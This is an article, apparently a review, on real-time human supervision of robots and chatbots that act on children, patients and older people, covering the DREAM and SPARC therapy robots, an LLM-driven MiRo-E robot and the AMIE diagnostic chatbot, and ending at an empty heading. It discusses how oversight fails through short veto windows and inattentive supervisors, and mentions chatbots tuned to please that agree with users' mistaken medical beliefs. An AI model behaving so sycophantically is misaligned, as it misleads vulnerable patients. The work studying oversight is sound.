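# Real-time human supervision of autonomous systems that act on children, patients and older people

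## What a supervisor must be able to do

In real-time human supervision of an autonomous system, a person watches the system while it acts and can stop, correct or replace its actions. Psychologists and engineers have studied such supervision for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factories. It has since spread to clinics, schools and homes through the use of robots, insulin pumps and conversational AI. These systems act directly on children, patients and older people, some of whom cannot intervene themselves.

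In a therapy session, a four-year-old with autism sits across a table from a small humanoid robot and plays a game of copying its movements. The robot waves, cameras record the child's gaze and arms, and software uses the recording to choose the robot's next move, which might be praise or another try at the wave. A therapist next to the table watches the child and a screen showing the chosen move, and can cancel it and choose a different one. The European DREAM project built a system along these lines. In this example, the therapist is the supervisor, the robot with its cameras and software is the system, and the child is the recipient, the person on whom the system acts.

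The person an autonomous system acts on can also be its supervisor. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, discuss automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, in which a sensor reads the wearer's glucose and an algorithm adjusts a pump. The wearer is usually also the supervisor, though a parent or school nurse may supervise for a child. However, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, do not count a patient using a mental health chatbot as its supervisor. They suggest that AI psychotherapy may need a control room where staff can follow and join conversations, and that parents might supervise the AI their children use.

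The difference seems defensible. The pump wearer has a trend display, alarms and the authority to switch to manual dosing. Someone in a mental health crisis can close the chat window, but the crisis may have affected the judgement they need to decide to do so. Langer and colleagues also raise the case of smart toys, which may have no organisation to appoint a supervisor.

### What vulnerability changes

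An adult who gets bad directions from a phone can notice the mistake and take another road. But a four-year-old playing a waving game may not realise that the software has mistaken a good wave for a bad one, and may be unable to tell anyone that the game has become frightening. A child in a supportive chair or an older person in bed may be unable to move away. Smaller errors also do more harm, because a nudge that most adults would hardly feel can knock over someone with poor balance.

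Recipients may also trust the machine too much. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, explain how this could happen in conversation, though they do not test their explanation experimentally. Chatbots tuned to please their users tend to agree with them, and users can mistake fluent, confident agreement for confirmation. For example, a patient who tells a chatbot a mistaken medical belief and is not corrected may think they have received a second opinion.

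*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) starts from the common definition of vulnerability as a raised risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself, or both, and separates three sources of it. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people, and varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing one's home in a flood. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, and also from protective measures that backfire. The paper's example is a person with a cognitive disability whose carer abuses them. This example is relevant to supervision because appointing a supervisor gives one more person power over the recipient.

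A supervisor has to compensate for different limitations depending on why the recipient is vulnerable, and even age affects toddlers and older people differently. *ARGOS* (2026), a method for generating robot safety requirements automatically, defines a toddler as a child of one to three who is 70 to 95 centimetres tall. It defines an elderly person as someone of 65 or over who sees less well in dim light, reacts more slowly to moving objects and loses balance more easily after a push to the upper body. These are working definitions for designers, not injury data, and many people of 66 do not fit them. But they show why a supervisor of a moving robot cannot rely on the recipient to get out of the way and has to act before contact. Children also face a risk that nobody will detect by watching a single conversation. Xu and colleagues worry that thousands of ordinary, friendly exchanges will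 teach a child what a relationship is before the child can question the lesson. Protection against that has to be in place before the conversation starts.

A person who is ill can suddenly lose the ability to supervise a system and regain it an hour later. Someone with diabetes may supervise an insulin pump well all day, but severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous drop in blood glucose, can cause seizures or unconsciousness. That person then cannot intervene when intervention is most needed, so someone else has to be within reach.

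Dementia can take away a person's ability to recognise an error while leaving speech and movement largely intact. The person may sincerely say that everything is fine when the system has made a mistake. A supervisor therefore cannot wait for a complaint and needs an independent way to check what the system has said or done.

A child with a physical disability may understand exactly what a robot has got wrong but be unable to say so or push it away. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of children with cerebral palsy have an intellectual impairment. Most do not, but many have trouble articulating words or controlling their movements. These children need a way to object, perhaps a switch or an agreed signal, and a supervisor who watches for it. The supervisor should not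 take over the child's decisions. The paper adds that clinicians often make assumptions about these children's cognitive ability without assessing it. The twenty robot studies it reviewed included few children with severe motor or communication impairments, so there is least evidence about the children who would find it hardest to object.

Xu and colleagues argue that when someone is in acute distress and their life is in danger, a chatbot should interrupt the normal conversation, say plainly that the situation is urgent and point to emergency help, because skilful soothing can delay the person from seeking it. They think this would be a mistake for someone living with a long-term disability or chronic pain, who needs practical answers and some privacy without every conversation becoming a crisis procedure.

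These causes don't divide people into neat groups. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which category's rules should apply. Applying the strictest rule from every category would place the most restrictions on the people with the most needs. Rogers and colleagues warn that labelling whole groups as vulnerable invites paternalism and stereotyping, and misses people who fit no label. Xu and colleagues would still treat group membership as a reason to raise the starting level of protection, but would base the response on what is happening in the interaction. This is sensible advice for a supervisor, although following it takes a good deal more judgement than applying a list of protected groups.

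### The supervisor's loop

Supervision is a loop of four steps. The supervisor perceives what the system is doing and how the recipient is responding, judges whether something is wrong and what would help, and intervenes. The intervention then takes effect on the recipient. Gaube and colleagues divide the loop slightly differently, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, with the results feeding back into monitoring.

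Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for perceiving and judging: the relevant cues have to reach the supervisor in time, and the supervisor has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A therapist may see a child turn away from the robot and still have to work out whether the child is upset, bored or looking for a parent. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which evidence accumulates until it is strong enough to justify acting. A therapist who sets that threshold too low cancels the robot's move at every hesitation and ends up running the session by hand, while one who waits for certainty lets bad moves through.

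To intervene, a supervisor must then be able to act and have an action worth taking. Being able to act requires authority as well as skill, so supervision is incomplete if a night carer knows how to stop a robot but lacks permission to do so. The action must be available at that moment and suit the problem, without requiring too much effort or causing too much disruption.

The effect should be a separate step because it can lag well behind the intervention. After a parent suspends a child's insulin pump, the insulin already in the child's body (shown on pump displays as "insulin on board") keeps lowering the glucose level. Similarly, stopping a chatbot does not undo the effect of a sentence the patient has already read.

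### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a supervisor must meet to reduce risk effectively, and that are enough when all four hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On that definition, a supervisor who lacks any one of these has only nominal control, however strong the other three are.

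Causal power means that the supervisor can change what the system does, or at least its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A working button can be just as useless if the supervisor has no time to press it, for example if the therapist's screen offers the cancel button for only a fraction of a second before the robot moves.

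Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect, but it has to cover the fault in question. If an insulin pump is blocked, for example, its delivery log may record doses that never reached the child. A parent who relies on the log may have full authority over the pump and want to help, but would see no reason to intervene.

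Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the supervisor's ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. In their example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect, which is a risk for parents who answer a device at night. A quick reaction is still compatible with self-control. In their view, someone who hits a stop button by reflex as a factory robot is about to injure a worker has made a real decision.

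Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four conditions, require the supervisor to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A conflict of roles is probably a more common problem than ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must keep an AI hiring tool fair but also interview only the best candidates. A therapist running a trial that needs complete sessions faces a similar conflict when a child starts to look unhappy. A supervisor who must file a report after each override, and expects to have trouble justifying it, may also let a doubtful action pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly.

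According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. So a supervisor who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if preventing it was part of the job. Supervisors may sense this. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This result fits the theory, but it concerns what people felt and does not show how well they supervised. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of control" for the design failure in which an organisation gives someone responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on AI that interacts directly with people, identifies the same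 danger in European law's current concept of oversight.

The four conditions are a conceptual proposal. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a supervisor effective if he or she is effective enough for the setting, but they do not try to determine how much is enough. A glance every few minutes might be enough for a robot that tells stories, but it would be far too little for one that lifts people out of bed.

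### Who chooses the machine's actions

How much the supervisor has to do also depends on who chooses the machine's next action. In a Wizard of Oz set-up, a hidden operator picks each of a robot's gestures and phrases, while the child believes the robot is acting by itself. Researchers can get rich social behaviour this way without building complex software, but the operator has to work throughout the session, which makes the method hard to sustain as routine therapy. A fully autonomous system removes that work by choosing and carrying out its own actions, but no human can override them as it runs. In therapy, this would require software that never misjudges the child's state or the purpose of the exercise, and no such software exists. Under supervised autonomy, which lies between the two, the system chooses its own actions and a human can override them.

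Supervised autonomy takes less work than Wizard of Oz control, but the robot usually carries on when the supervisor stops paying attention, so the supervisor's silence has the same effect as approval. A Wizard of Oz robot does nothing new when its operator looks away. Some supervised designs avoid this problem by waiting for an explicit yes before each action, but this brings back much of the operator's workload.

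People have supervised these systems in five main ways. A therapist can approve or veto each of a robot's actions before the robot takes it. A clinician can watch a patient's conversation with an AI live, with the power to stop it. Staff in another building can supervise a robot in an older person's home, seeing only what its sensors and the network connection deliver. A parent or nurse can do other things until a device sounds an alarm. Finally, the person receiving help can control the system themselves, as many adults with insulin pumps do.

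## Approving or vetoing each action before it happens

A supervisor who checks each action before the robot performs it can prevent mistakes instead of correcting them afterwards. The supervisor has to decide within the veto window, the delay between the software announcing an action and the robot performing it. The window must be long enough for the supervisor to react, but if it is too long, the robot responds late, for example by praising a child for something the child did several seconds earlier.

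The DREAM project, which began in 2014, built its therapy robot on this principle. Its designers knew that their software would make mistakes, and they also had to consider public opinion. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey in which 85% of respondents found robots acceptable in autism therapy, but only 26% accepted robots that replace therapists. Fewer than half of the respondents were parents of autistic children, therapists or teachers, so the figures are only a rough guide to what families want.

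### From the cameras to the therapist's screen

DREAM uses a NAO robot. In the research set-up, three colour cameras and two Kinects, which also measure depth, record the session. The software picks the camera with the best view of the child's face and estimates where the child is looking. It also follows ten points on the body to recognise gestures, detects speech and tracks the toys on the table.

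All of these measurements can be wrong. Body tracking is less accurate when one part of the body hides another, and object tracking needs a plain background such as a white table. In 2017 the speech recogniser worked only in English, although the project recruited most of its trial children in Romania. The facial-expression software identified the right emotion 63.71% of the time under real-life conditions, and happiness was the easiest expression to detect. Emotions are hard to identify partly because children often show several at once, and a label such as "sad" or "surprised" may not fit any of them well.

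The next stage uses the measurements to assess the child. A first set of classifiers, trained on sessions labelled by therapists, gives a probability for each behaviour on the therapists' list. A second set combines these probabilities with the history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the task is going. The classifiers can return no result, so the part of the software that chooses the robot's actions has to allow for this.

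This controller has three layers:

- The reactive layer produces blinking, glances towards sounds and protective movements during a fall. It responds at once, since nobody could approve the response to a fall in time.
- The deliberative layer follows a script written by the clinicians and normally proposes its next step. If the child looks away and seems to have lost interest, it can leave the script and propose something to regain the child's attention.
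- The self-monitoring layer handles trouble. In the 2017 design, it raises an alarm when the robot cannot act because of a technical fault or an ethical problem, and it also carries out the therapist's overrides.

After an alarm, the robot is designed to switch to neutral behaviour and call for the therapist. This is its fallback state, the condition a system enters when someone stops it or it loses its supervisor. The designers rejected a simple freeze because a robot that stops mid-gesture may look unnatural to the child. By 2019, however, the self-monitoring layer only kept a log and passed on overrides. The automatic alarm was still a plan, so the therapist had to spot the problems it was supposed to flag.

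The therapist's screen shows the script on the left and alternative actions on the right. The therapist can reject the proposed action and pick another. There is also an emergency stop.

DREAM's *D6.3.2 Deliberative Subsystem* (2016), a project report on the layer that proposes the robot's actions, requires every action to be therapeutically correct, the robot to adapt to the child, and the therapist's workload to be as low as possible. The first and last requirements are hard to reconcile while the software still makes mistakes, because someone has to check its proposals, which adds work.

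### The trials with children

The project first tested the therapy without autonomy, using a robot under Wizard of Oz control with eleven children aged three to five. Each child had six to eight baseline sessions, then eight sessions with a human partner and eight with the robot in random order. The robot taught turn-taking as well as the human or better, especially to children who started with little skill. Most children did equally well with either partner at joint attention, which means attending to the same object as another person. The robot seemed less effective for imitation, although most of the children could imitate well before treatment.

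The team then tested supervised autonomy in a randomised trial registered as NCT03323931. By the 2019 interim results, the trial had recruited 27 children, of whom 21 had finished. Children in both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking, and the robot group did not differ significantly from the group receiving standard therapy. However, a trial this small can easily fail to detect a real difference.

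The final results are stronger. David and colleagues (2025) report two randomised trials in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. The first appears to be the completed version of the registered trial. Among its 69 children, whose mean age was 4.4, twelve sessions with the robot produced outcomes equivalent to those of conventional treatment, and the children were more engaged. The second trial tested a simpler set-up for schools and homes with 63 children, whose mean age was 5.9. After five sessions, outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

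*DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2019) describes how the team simplified the system for everyday use. The research version needed a therapist beside the child and an assistant to control the robot. DREAM Lite gave both jobs to the therapist, who used a tablet, and removed the external cameras and sensors. Mazel and Matu acknowledge that this greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions, so the therapist did both jobs with less help from the software. If the second trial is the one they had under way in 2019, it included very little therapy on which to judge the treatment, since only three of its five sessions were treatment and the other two were assessments.

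Both trials compared robot therapy as a whole with other treatment, so they cannot show how much the therapist's veto contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the same robot with and without a supervisor, and counting the overrides.

There is little evidence from supervisors. Four therapists who had used the system for about six months on average answered a short email survey. On a five-point scale, they gave it average scores of 4.1 for usefulness and 4.2 for ease of use. Ease of learning averaged 3.8, but scores ranged from 2 to 5, so at least one therapist found it hard to learn. They asked for more accurate recognition and a simpler screen. Their answers are weak evidence of how a new therapist would cope, because all four had already used the system for months.

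### A robot that learns from its supervisor

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) was DREAM's attempt to reduce the supervisor's workload. The robot starts with no behaviour of its own and performs only the actions the supervisor selects. As it learns from those selections, it begins to propose actions. The supervisor can confirm a proposal, refuse it or choose something else. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot performs the proposed action after a short delay. The designers expected the proposals to improve with practice, so that the supervisor would need to intervene less often.

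*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) found that, in a robot-teaching task, SPARC made learning faster and safer than a method in which the human only gives rewards, without giving the teacher a high workload. But the early tests of SPARC used simulations, or a second robot in place of a child.

The first test with children took place in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) had 75 children aged eight to ten play a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, where they had to keep animals alive by moving them to the right food. The robot could choose from 655 actions, including encouraging the child, repeating a rule and moving an animal closer to something it could eat. The software described each situation with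 210 numbers, such as the animals' energy and the time since the child last touched the screen.

The children were split into three groups of 25. In the first group, the robot explained the game and then gave no help. In the second, a teacher supervised the robot through SPARC while it learned. In the third, the robot acted autonomously, using what it had learned in the supervised sessions. One teacher, a psychology PhD student, supervised all 25 sessions in the second group. She knew nothing about the learning method or the hypotheses at the time, although she later became an author of the study.

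When the teacher chose an action, she could mark the features of the game that had prompted it, such as a particular animal's low energy. The software stored the action with those features. Twice a second, it compared the current situation with its stored examples and looked for an action to propose that had worked in similar situations. It gave a proposal a positive score if the teacher confirmed it and a negative score if she refused it.

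For the autonomous group, the researchers replaced the teacher's tablet with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay. The robot therefore behaved as it would have under a supervisor who never touched the screen, which makes the study a rare comparison between active supervision and no intervention.

The autonomous robot did about as well as the supervised one. Children in both groups discovered more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive robot. Senft and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which express how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference. Compared with the passive robot, the factor was 512 for the supervised robot and 246 for the autonomous one. Between the supervised and autonomous robots it was 0.15, which favours no difference by nearly seven to one. Animals also survived for similar lengths of time in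 those two groups.

The children nevertheless learned about as much with each robot. On average, those with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had lacked, compared with 11% for the supervised robot and 14% for the autonomous one, and the data favoured no difference between the groups. Senft and colleagues also accept that a random or hand-written set of robot actions might have worked as well as the learned one.

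The study does not show that supervision is unnecessary. A badly timed "well done" in a game about food webs does little harm, so the study could hardly have shown the value of preventing one. The autonomous robot also depended on 25 supervised training sessions. The researchers excluded from the analysis children with special educational needs, who might react quite differently to a mistake.

The data did not show the hoped-for fall in the teacher's workload. The numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last, yet she said that her workload had fallen. In session 3 she wrote in her diary that she was dismissing more suggestions than she wanted to. By session 12 she was letting the robot carry out many of them, and in session 13 she noticed that she had been "auto-skipping" good ones. She later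 described controlling the robot as "really easy", but still tended to reject valid suggestions.

Her account and the counts can both be right, because pressing a button takes less effort once it is familiar. Senft and colleagues also observed her typing notes on a laptop at the start of sessions while glancing at the robot's controls. They took this as a sign that the work had become easier. It could also mean she was paying less attention, which is a risk when the robot carries out any action she does not veto.

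### One minute with the twenty-third child

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute of play with the 23rd of the 25 supervised children, when the robot had almost finished its training. The robot made eight proposals in that minute.

| Time of proposal | Robot's proposal | Teacher's response | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 s | Congratulate | Wait | 1.0 s |
| 14.6 s | Encourage | Confirm | 2.3 s |
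| 20.6 s | Congratulate | Move dragonfly towards fly instead | 2.8 s |
| 30.7 s | Encourage | Wait | 1.1 s |
| 34.7 s | Remind of rules | Wait | 1.3 s |
| 38.3 s | Congratulate | Move mouse towards wheat instead | 6.1 s |
| 51.4 s | Congratulate | Confirm | 0.9 s |
| 54.4 s | Congratulate | Wait | 1.7 s |

The teacher confirmed only two of the eight. Half of her responses came within about a second and a half, and she never took longer than 1.7 seconds to tell the robot to wait. Choosing a different action took longer, presumably because she had to think of one and find it on the tablet. A window long enough for cancelling an action may therefore be too short for choosing another.

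The 6.1 seconds may not be a true response time. A more detailed version of the log records a "reset" 3.5 seconds after that proposal. Senft and colleagues do not explain the reset, but the proposal may have lapsed, and the teacher would then have been making a new decision rather than answering slowly. They also do not say how long the delay is before an uncancelled action goes ahead.

One of the teacher's corrections clearly helped. After she had the robot move the mouse towards the wheat, the child tried other animals and then fed the wheat to the mouse. About a second later, the robot proposed congratulating the child, and the teacher confirmed this in 0.9 seconds.

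Her first refusal is harder to interpret, because she stopped the robot from congratulating the child and then chose the same action 1.5 seconds later, after the child had fed an apple to the fly. The praise was suitable, but she wanted it later, so counting rejections overstates the number of real mistakes. This may also explain why a robot with so many rejected proposals did just as well when nobody rejected them.

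The log also shows a possible reason her workload stayed constant. A proposal arrived every seven or eight seconds, and she answered all of them, except possibly the one before the reset. Staying silent was supposed to save her effort, but she rarely did so in this minute. Senft and colleagues blame the frequency of the proposals, which sometimes left her too little time to evaluate them. This is only one minute from one teacher, but it fits what she wrote in her diary.

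### How many mistakes escape

A simple formula shows how the length of the veto window affects the number of mistakes that reach the child. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *d* the chance that the supervisor notices a wrong proposal and decides to cancel it. Let *F(W)* be the chance that a supervisor who has noticed it manages to cancel within a window of *W* seconds. Then:

Share of wrong actions that escape = 1 − *d* × *F(W)*

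Wrong actions carried out per 100 proposals = 100 × *e* × (1 − *d* × *F(W)*)

Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposals are wrong. The teacher's six rejections in the log, including the doubtful one, give a rough set of response times. For example, four of the six came within two seconds, so *F(2)* is about 0.67. The error rate and the chances of noticing in the table below are invented.

| Veto window | Rejections made in time | Wrong actions carried out if the supervisor notices 90% | Wrong actions carried out if the supervisor notices 50% |
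|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 3 of 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 s | 4 of 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 s | 5 of 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 s | 6 of 6 | 2 | 10 |

Lengthening the window for cancelling an action from 1.5 to 3 seconds cuts the mistakes that get past an attentive supervisor from eleven to five. A supervisor who misses half the mistakes gains much less, because extra time does not help them cancel mistakes they never notice.

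Technical delays shorten the time a supervisor has to respond. Esteban and colleagues report that DREAM had connection problems between the robot and the therapist's computer. If a proposal takes half a second to reach the screen, a two-second window leaves only 1.5 seconds, and the attentive supervisor lets eleven mistakes through instead of eight. Cancelling at this stage still stops the action before any movement begins, so the supervisor does not have to wait for a moving arm to stop.

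Improving a robot's accuracy can lead to more wrong actions if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose training reduces the robot's wrong proposals from twenty to ten in every hundred, but the supervisor relaxes and notices only half of the wrong ones. With a three-second veto window, about six wrong actions get through, compared with five before the training. Designers of learning robots should therefore measure the supervisor's attention as well as the robot's accuracy.

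The formula is probably optimistic. It treats noticing a mistake and judging it quickly as independent, but a subtle mistake is likely to be both harder to notice and slower to judge. It also counts all mistakes equally, although frightening a child is far worse than praising one too early.

A longer window can also make the robot respond too late. In *Designing socially assistive robots for clinical practice*, Oliva, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied what thirteen speech-language pathologists would want from a therapy robot. They point out that a late smile may confuse a child and fail to reinforce the behaviour it was meant to reward. A seven-second window might let the supervisor stop nearly every mistake they notice, but by then the child may have moved on to another animal. In the Plymouth log, the child often did so within two or three seconds.

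### When silence counts as consent

The choice between treating silence as consent, as SPARC does, and waiting for an explicit yes matters most when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

Suppose the robot makes the same hundred proposals, twenty of them wrong, to a supervisor who looks at the screen half the time but always judges correctly and quickly enough when looking. If the robot acts unless vetoed, it carries out all eighty good actions and ten of the wrong ones. If it needs approval for each action, it carries out none of the wrong actions but only forty of the good ones. These numbers are again only illustrative, and they assume careful approval. A supervisor who has to press "yes" hundreds of times may start pressing it without looking.

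Treating a supervisor's silence as consent seems reasonable when a robot is encouraging a child in a game, because too much waiting would make the robot useless and an occasional misplaced compliment does little harm. The rule is a poor one for touching a child or raising a subject that might cause distress, because one mistake could outweigh many successes. A robot could take harmless actions unless the supervisor objects, and wait for approval of the rest. Someone would still have to decide beforehand which actions are harmless for a particular child. DREAM's design already let therapists rule out behaviours to which a child was sensitive, so the necessary information might often be available.

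Relying on the supervisor to cancel actions also makes the record of a session harder to interpret. If the robot acted and nobody cancelled, the supervisor may have agreed, hesitated too long or been looking at the child. Sterz and colleagues require an effective supervisor to know enough about what the system is doing, and an uncancelled action isn't evidence that the supervisor did. A log of explicit approvals at least shows that someone pressed a button. It would help a therapist reviewing a session that went badly to know which of the robot's actions a person had decided to allow.

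A supervisor's lapses have longer-lasting effects when the system learns from them, as SPARC does by treating each decision, including passive acceptance, as feedback. If a bad proposal goes unnoticed because the teacher is writing a note, the robot can learn it as good behaviour and may propose it again. Each refusal counts against an action, so a teacher who refuses good proposals out of habit can teach the robot to avoid them. The Plymouth teacher's "auto-skipping" may have had this effect on some useful actions, which could be another reason why acceptance never rose.

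One remedy would be for the robot to learn only from explicit decisions and ignore silence. It would learn more slowly, but from better evidence. Senft and colleagues suggest giving the teacher more control over the learning process, such as by letting her adjust the algorithm's settings. A control that made the robot propose actions less often might have helped this teacher more than a better algorithm.

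### Robots that compose their own sentences

Checking each action is easier when the supervisor already knows the possible actions. The Plymouth teacher could recognise "congratulate" at a glance. A robot that uses a language model can say something new each time, so the supervisor has to read or hear the sentence to judge it.

Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, tested an LLM-powered socially assistive robot with a ten-year-old girl with ADHD and her mother, and with a ten-year-old autistic girl and her father. Each pair had 15 minutes to build a Lego model. One person had the instructions but could not touch the bricks, while the other built the model without seeing the instructions. The robot, MiRo-E, which looks like a small animal, sat between them and tried to help when they became stressed.

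The researchers watched from outside the room and chose when the robot should step in. They had five interventions available, including a breathing exercise and an invitation to stroke the robot. Each came with written instructions for the language model and a set of robot movements. Once a researcher started an intervention, the model wrote what the robot said. Li and colleagues do not describe anyone approving the robot's sentences before it spoke them.

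They call this supervised autonomy, but unlike the teacher in Plymouth, the supervisors approved only the purpose of a conversation in advance and left the wording to the software. This avoids too many approval requests, but it would not stop the software from saying something unsuitable in a conversation with a suitable purpose.

Approving every sentence would be slow. Li and colleagues note that people in conversation usually reply within about 300 milliseconds. At an illustrative reading speed of four words a second, a supervisor would need five seconds to read a 20-word reply. MiRo-E was already slow to respond without this check. To protect the families' privacy, the researchers ran a small language model on local computers instead of sending speech to an online service. They suggest that the robot could start speaking before the model has finished its reply. This would make the conversation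 more natural, but the supervisor could no longer check the whole reply first. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a supervisor would still need as long to read each sentence.

In the pilot, both parents said they felt acknowledged when the robot recognised their stress, and the robot distracted the girl with ADHD when she was close to an emotional meltdown. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and two families are too few to show that the robot reduced stress. The robot also had trouble telling who was speaking. In one conversation meant for the father, his daughter answered first, but the robot kept addressing him. To catch this, a supervisor would have needed to see whom the robot was addressing as well as the text of its reply, because the text itself could be suitable for the father.

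If a supervisor must start each intervention by hand, the robot cannot help when the supervisor does nothing. Treating silence as consent has the opposite problem, because the robot acts unless the supervisor objects. Between interventions, the MiRo-E robot closed its eyes and lowered its head as if asleep, and its language model was switched off. An autistic girl tried to wake it, asking it to talk to her because she was stressed.

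## Watching a conversation live with the power to stop it

Checking every reply before the patient sees it makes a conversation very slow. A supervisor can instead read along as the software replies and break in when necessary. But the patient sees a bad sentence as soon as the supervisor does, so the supervisor can only correct it and prevent the next one.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. The study ran from April to November 2025 in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston.

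### A doctor on the other side of the screen

The patients had booked urgent care appointments. Up to five days beforehand, each had a typed conversation with AMIE. The chatbot asked about the complaint, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them, and listed possible diagnoses to raise at the appointment. The doctor due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary.

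During the chat, the patient shared their screen over a secure video call with a physician, who read the messages as they appeared. The patient knew that somebody was watching but saw only AMIE, because the physician's camera and microphone were off. AMIE wrote its own messages, so this was not a Wizard of Oz set-up.

Seven physicians shared the job of supervisor. Their training told them to interrupt the chat in any of four situations:

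- They had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the conversation with the AI.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient explicitly asked to end the session.

A safety stop is an interruption under criteria fixed in advance. Fixed criteria help a supervisor who might otherwise hesitate to spoil a colleague's experiment, because the study team has already agreed that these situations justify stopping. The criterion of clinical harm still leaves a lot to the physician's judgement. Brodeur and colleagues say they deliberately kept the criteria flexible so that many kinds of trouble would qualify.

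After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, dealt with any concerns and corrected any errors AMIE had made. This debrief meant supervisors could correct a small mistake a few minutes later instead of stopping the chat, which probably reduced the number of stops.

The team began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. The review led to no changes. A pilot of this size can reveal a screen-sharing method that regularly fails, but it can easily miss rarer problems. A fault that affects one conversation in twenty has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten conversations.

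### No stops and three remarks

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical problems on their side, and five because the system failed. Two more left because they wanted to discuss topics the study excluded, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. The supervisors never stopped a conversation for safety reasons.

The supervising doctors never stopped a chat, but on three occasions a doctor said something to the patient, during the chat or at the end of it. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had placed the patient's past surgery in the future.

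The supervision kept some patients out because it relied on screen sharing, which required a laptop or desktop computer. Some patients also needed a lot of help with passwords and permissions before they could begin. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent care visits during the study, but about half of the participants were under 50. Brodeur and colleagues think the computer requirement probably contributed to this difference. The supervisors also noticed that older patients' chats often took longer, because these patients typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe, so supervising them live may take more staff time.

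### How much zero proves

If a supervisor has a probability *p* of stopping any one conversation, the chance of seeing no stops in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest stop rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate of stops were about 3%, a study of 100 conversations would still see none about one time in twenty. For large samples, the rate that gives this one-in-twenty chance is close to three divided by the number of conversations.

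| Conversations without a stop | 95% upper bound on the stop rate |
|---|---|
| 10, the size of the pilot | 26% |
| 50, the number completed after a change of model | 5.8% |
| 100, all completed conversations | 3.0% |
| 3,000, for comparison | 0.1% |

The row for 50 conversations matters because the team changed AMIE's underlying model halfway through. AMIE had become slow, so they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the evidence for the Flash version comes from only half the sample.

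A rate of 3% would be high in routine use. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, and 3% of those is about 43. The true rate could also be close to zero, and 100 conversations are too few to tell.

This calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of stops. The rate of dangerous conversations, which is what matters to patients, could be higher, because a dangerous conversation that the supervisor misses is recorded in the same way as a safe one. If supervisors recognise only half of the conversations they should stop, this result is consistent with up to 6% of conversations being dangerous.

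There is some evidence that the supervisors didn't miss much. Three physicians who hadn't supervised the conversation later rated each one. Most ratings were favourable, and the few unfavourable ones concerned gaps in the medical, family or medication history. However, they were judging AMIE's conversation, not whether the supervisor should have stepped in. Some harms also build up too gradually to justify a stop at any single message. In interviews, supervisors raised the risk that AMIE would give too much validation to patients with health anxiety.

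A better test of the supervisors would use actors who play patients and mention scripted warning signs. The researchers would then know how many signs the actors gave, and could measure how many the supervisors caught and how quickly.

### Who was not in the study

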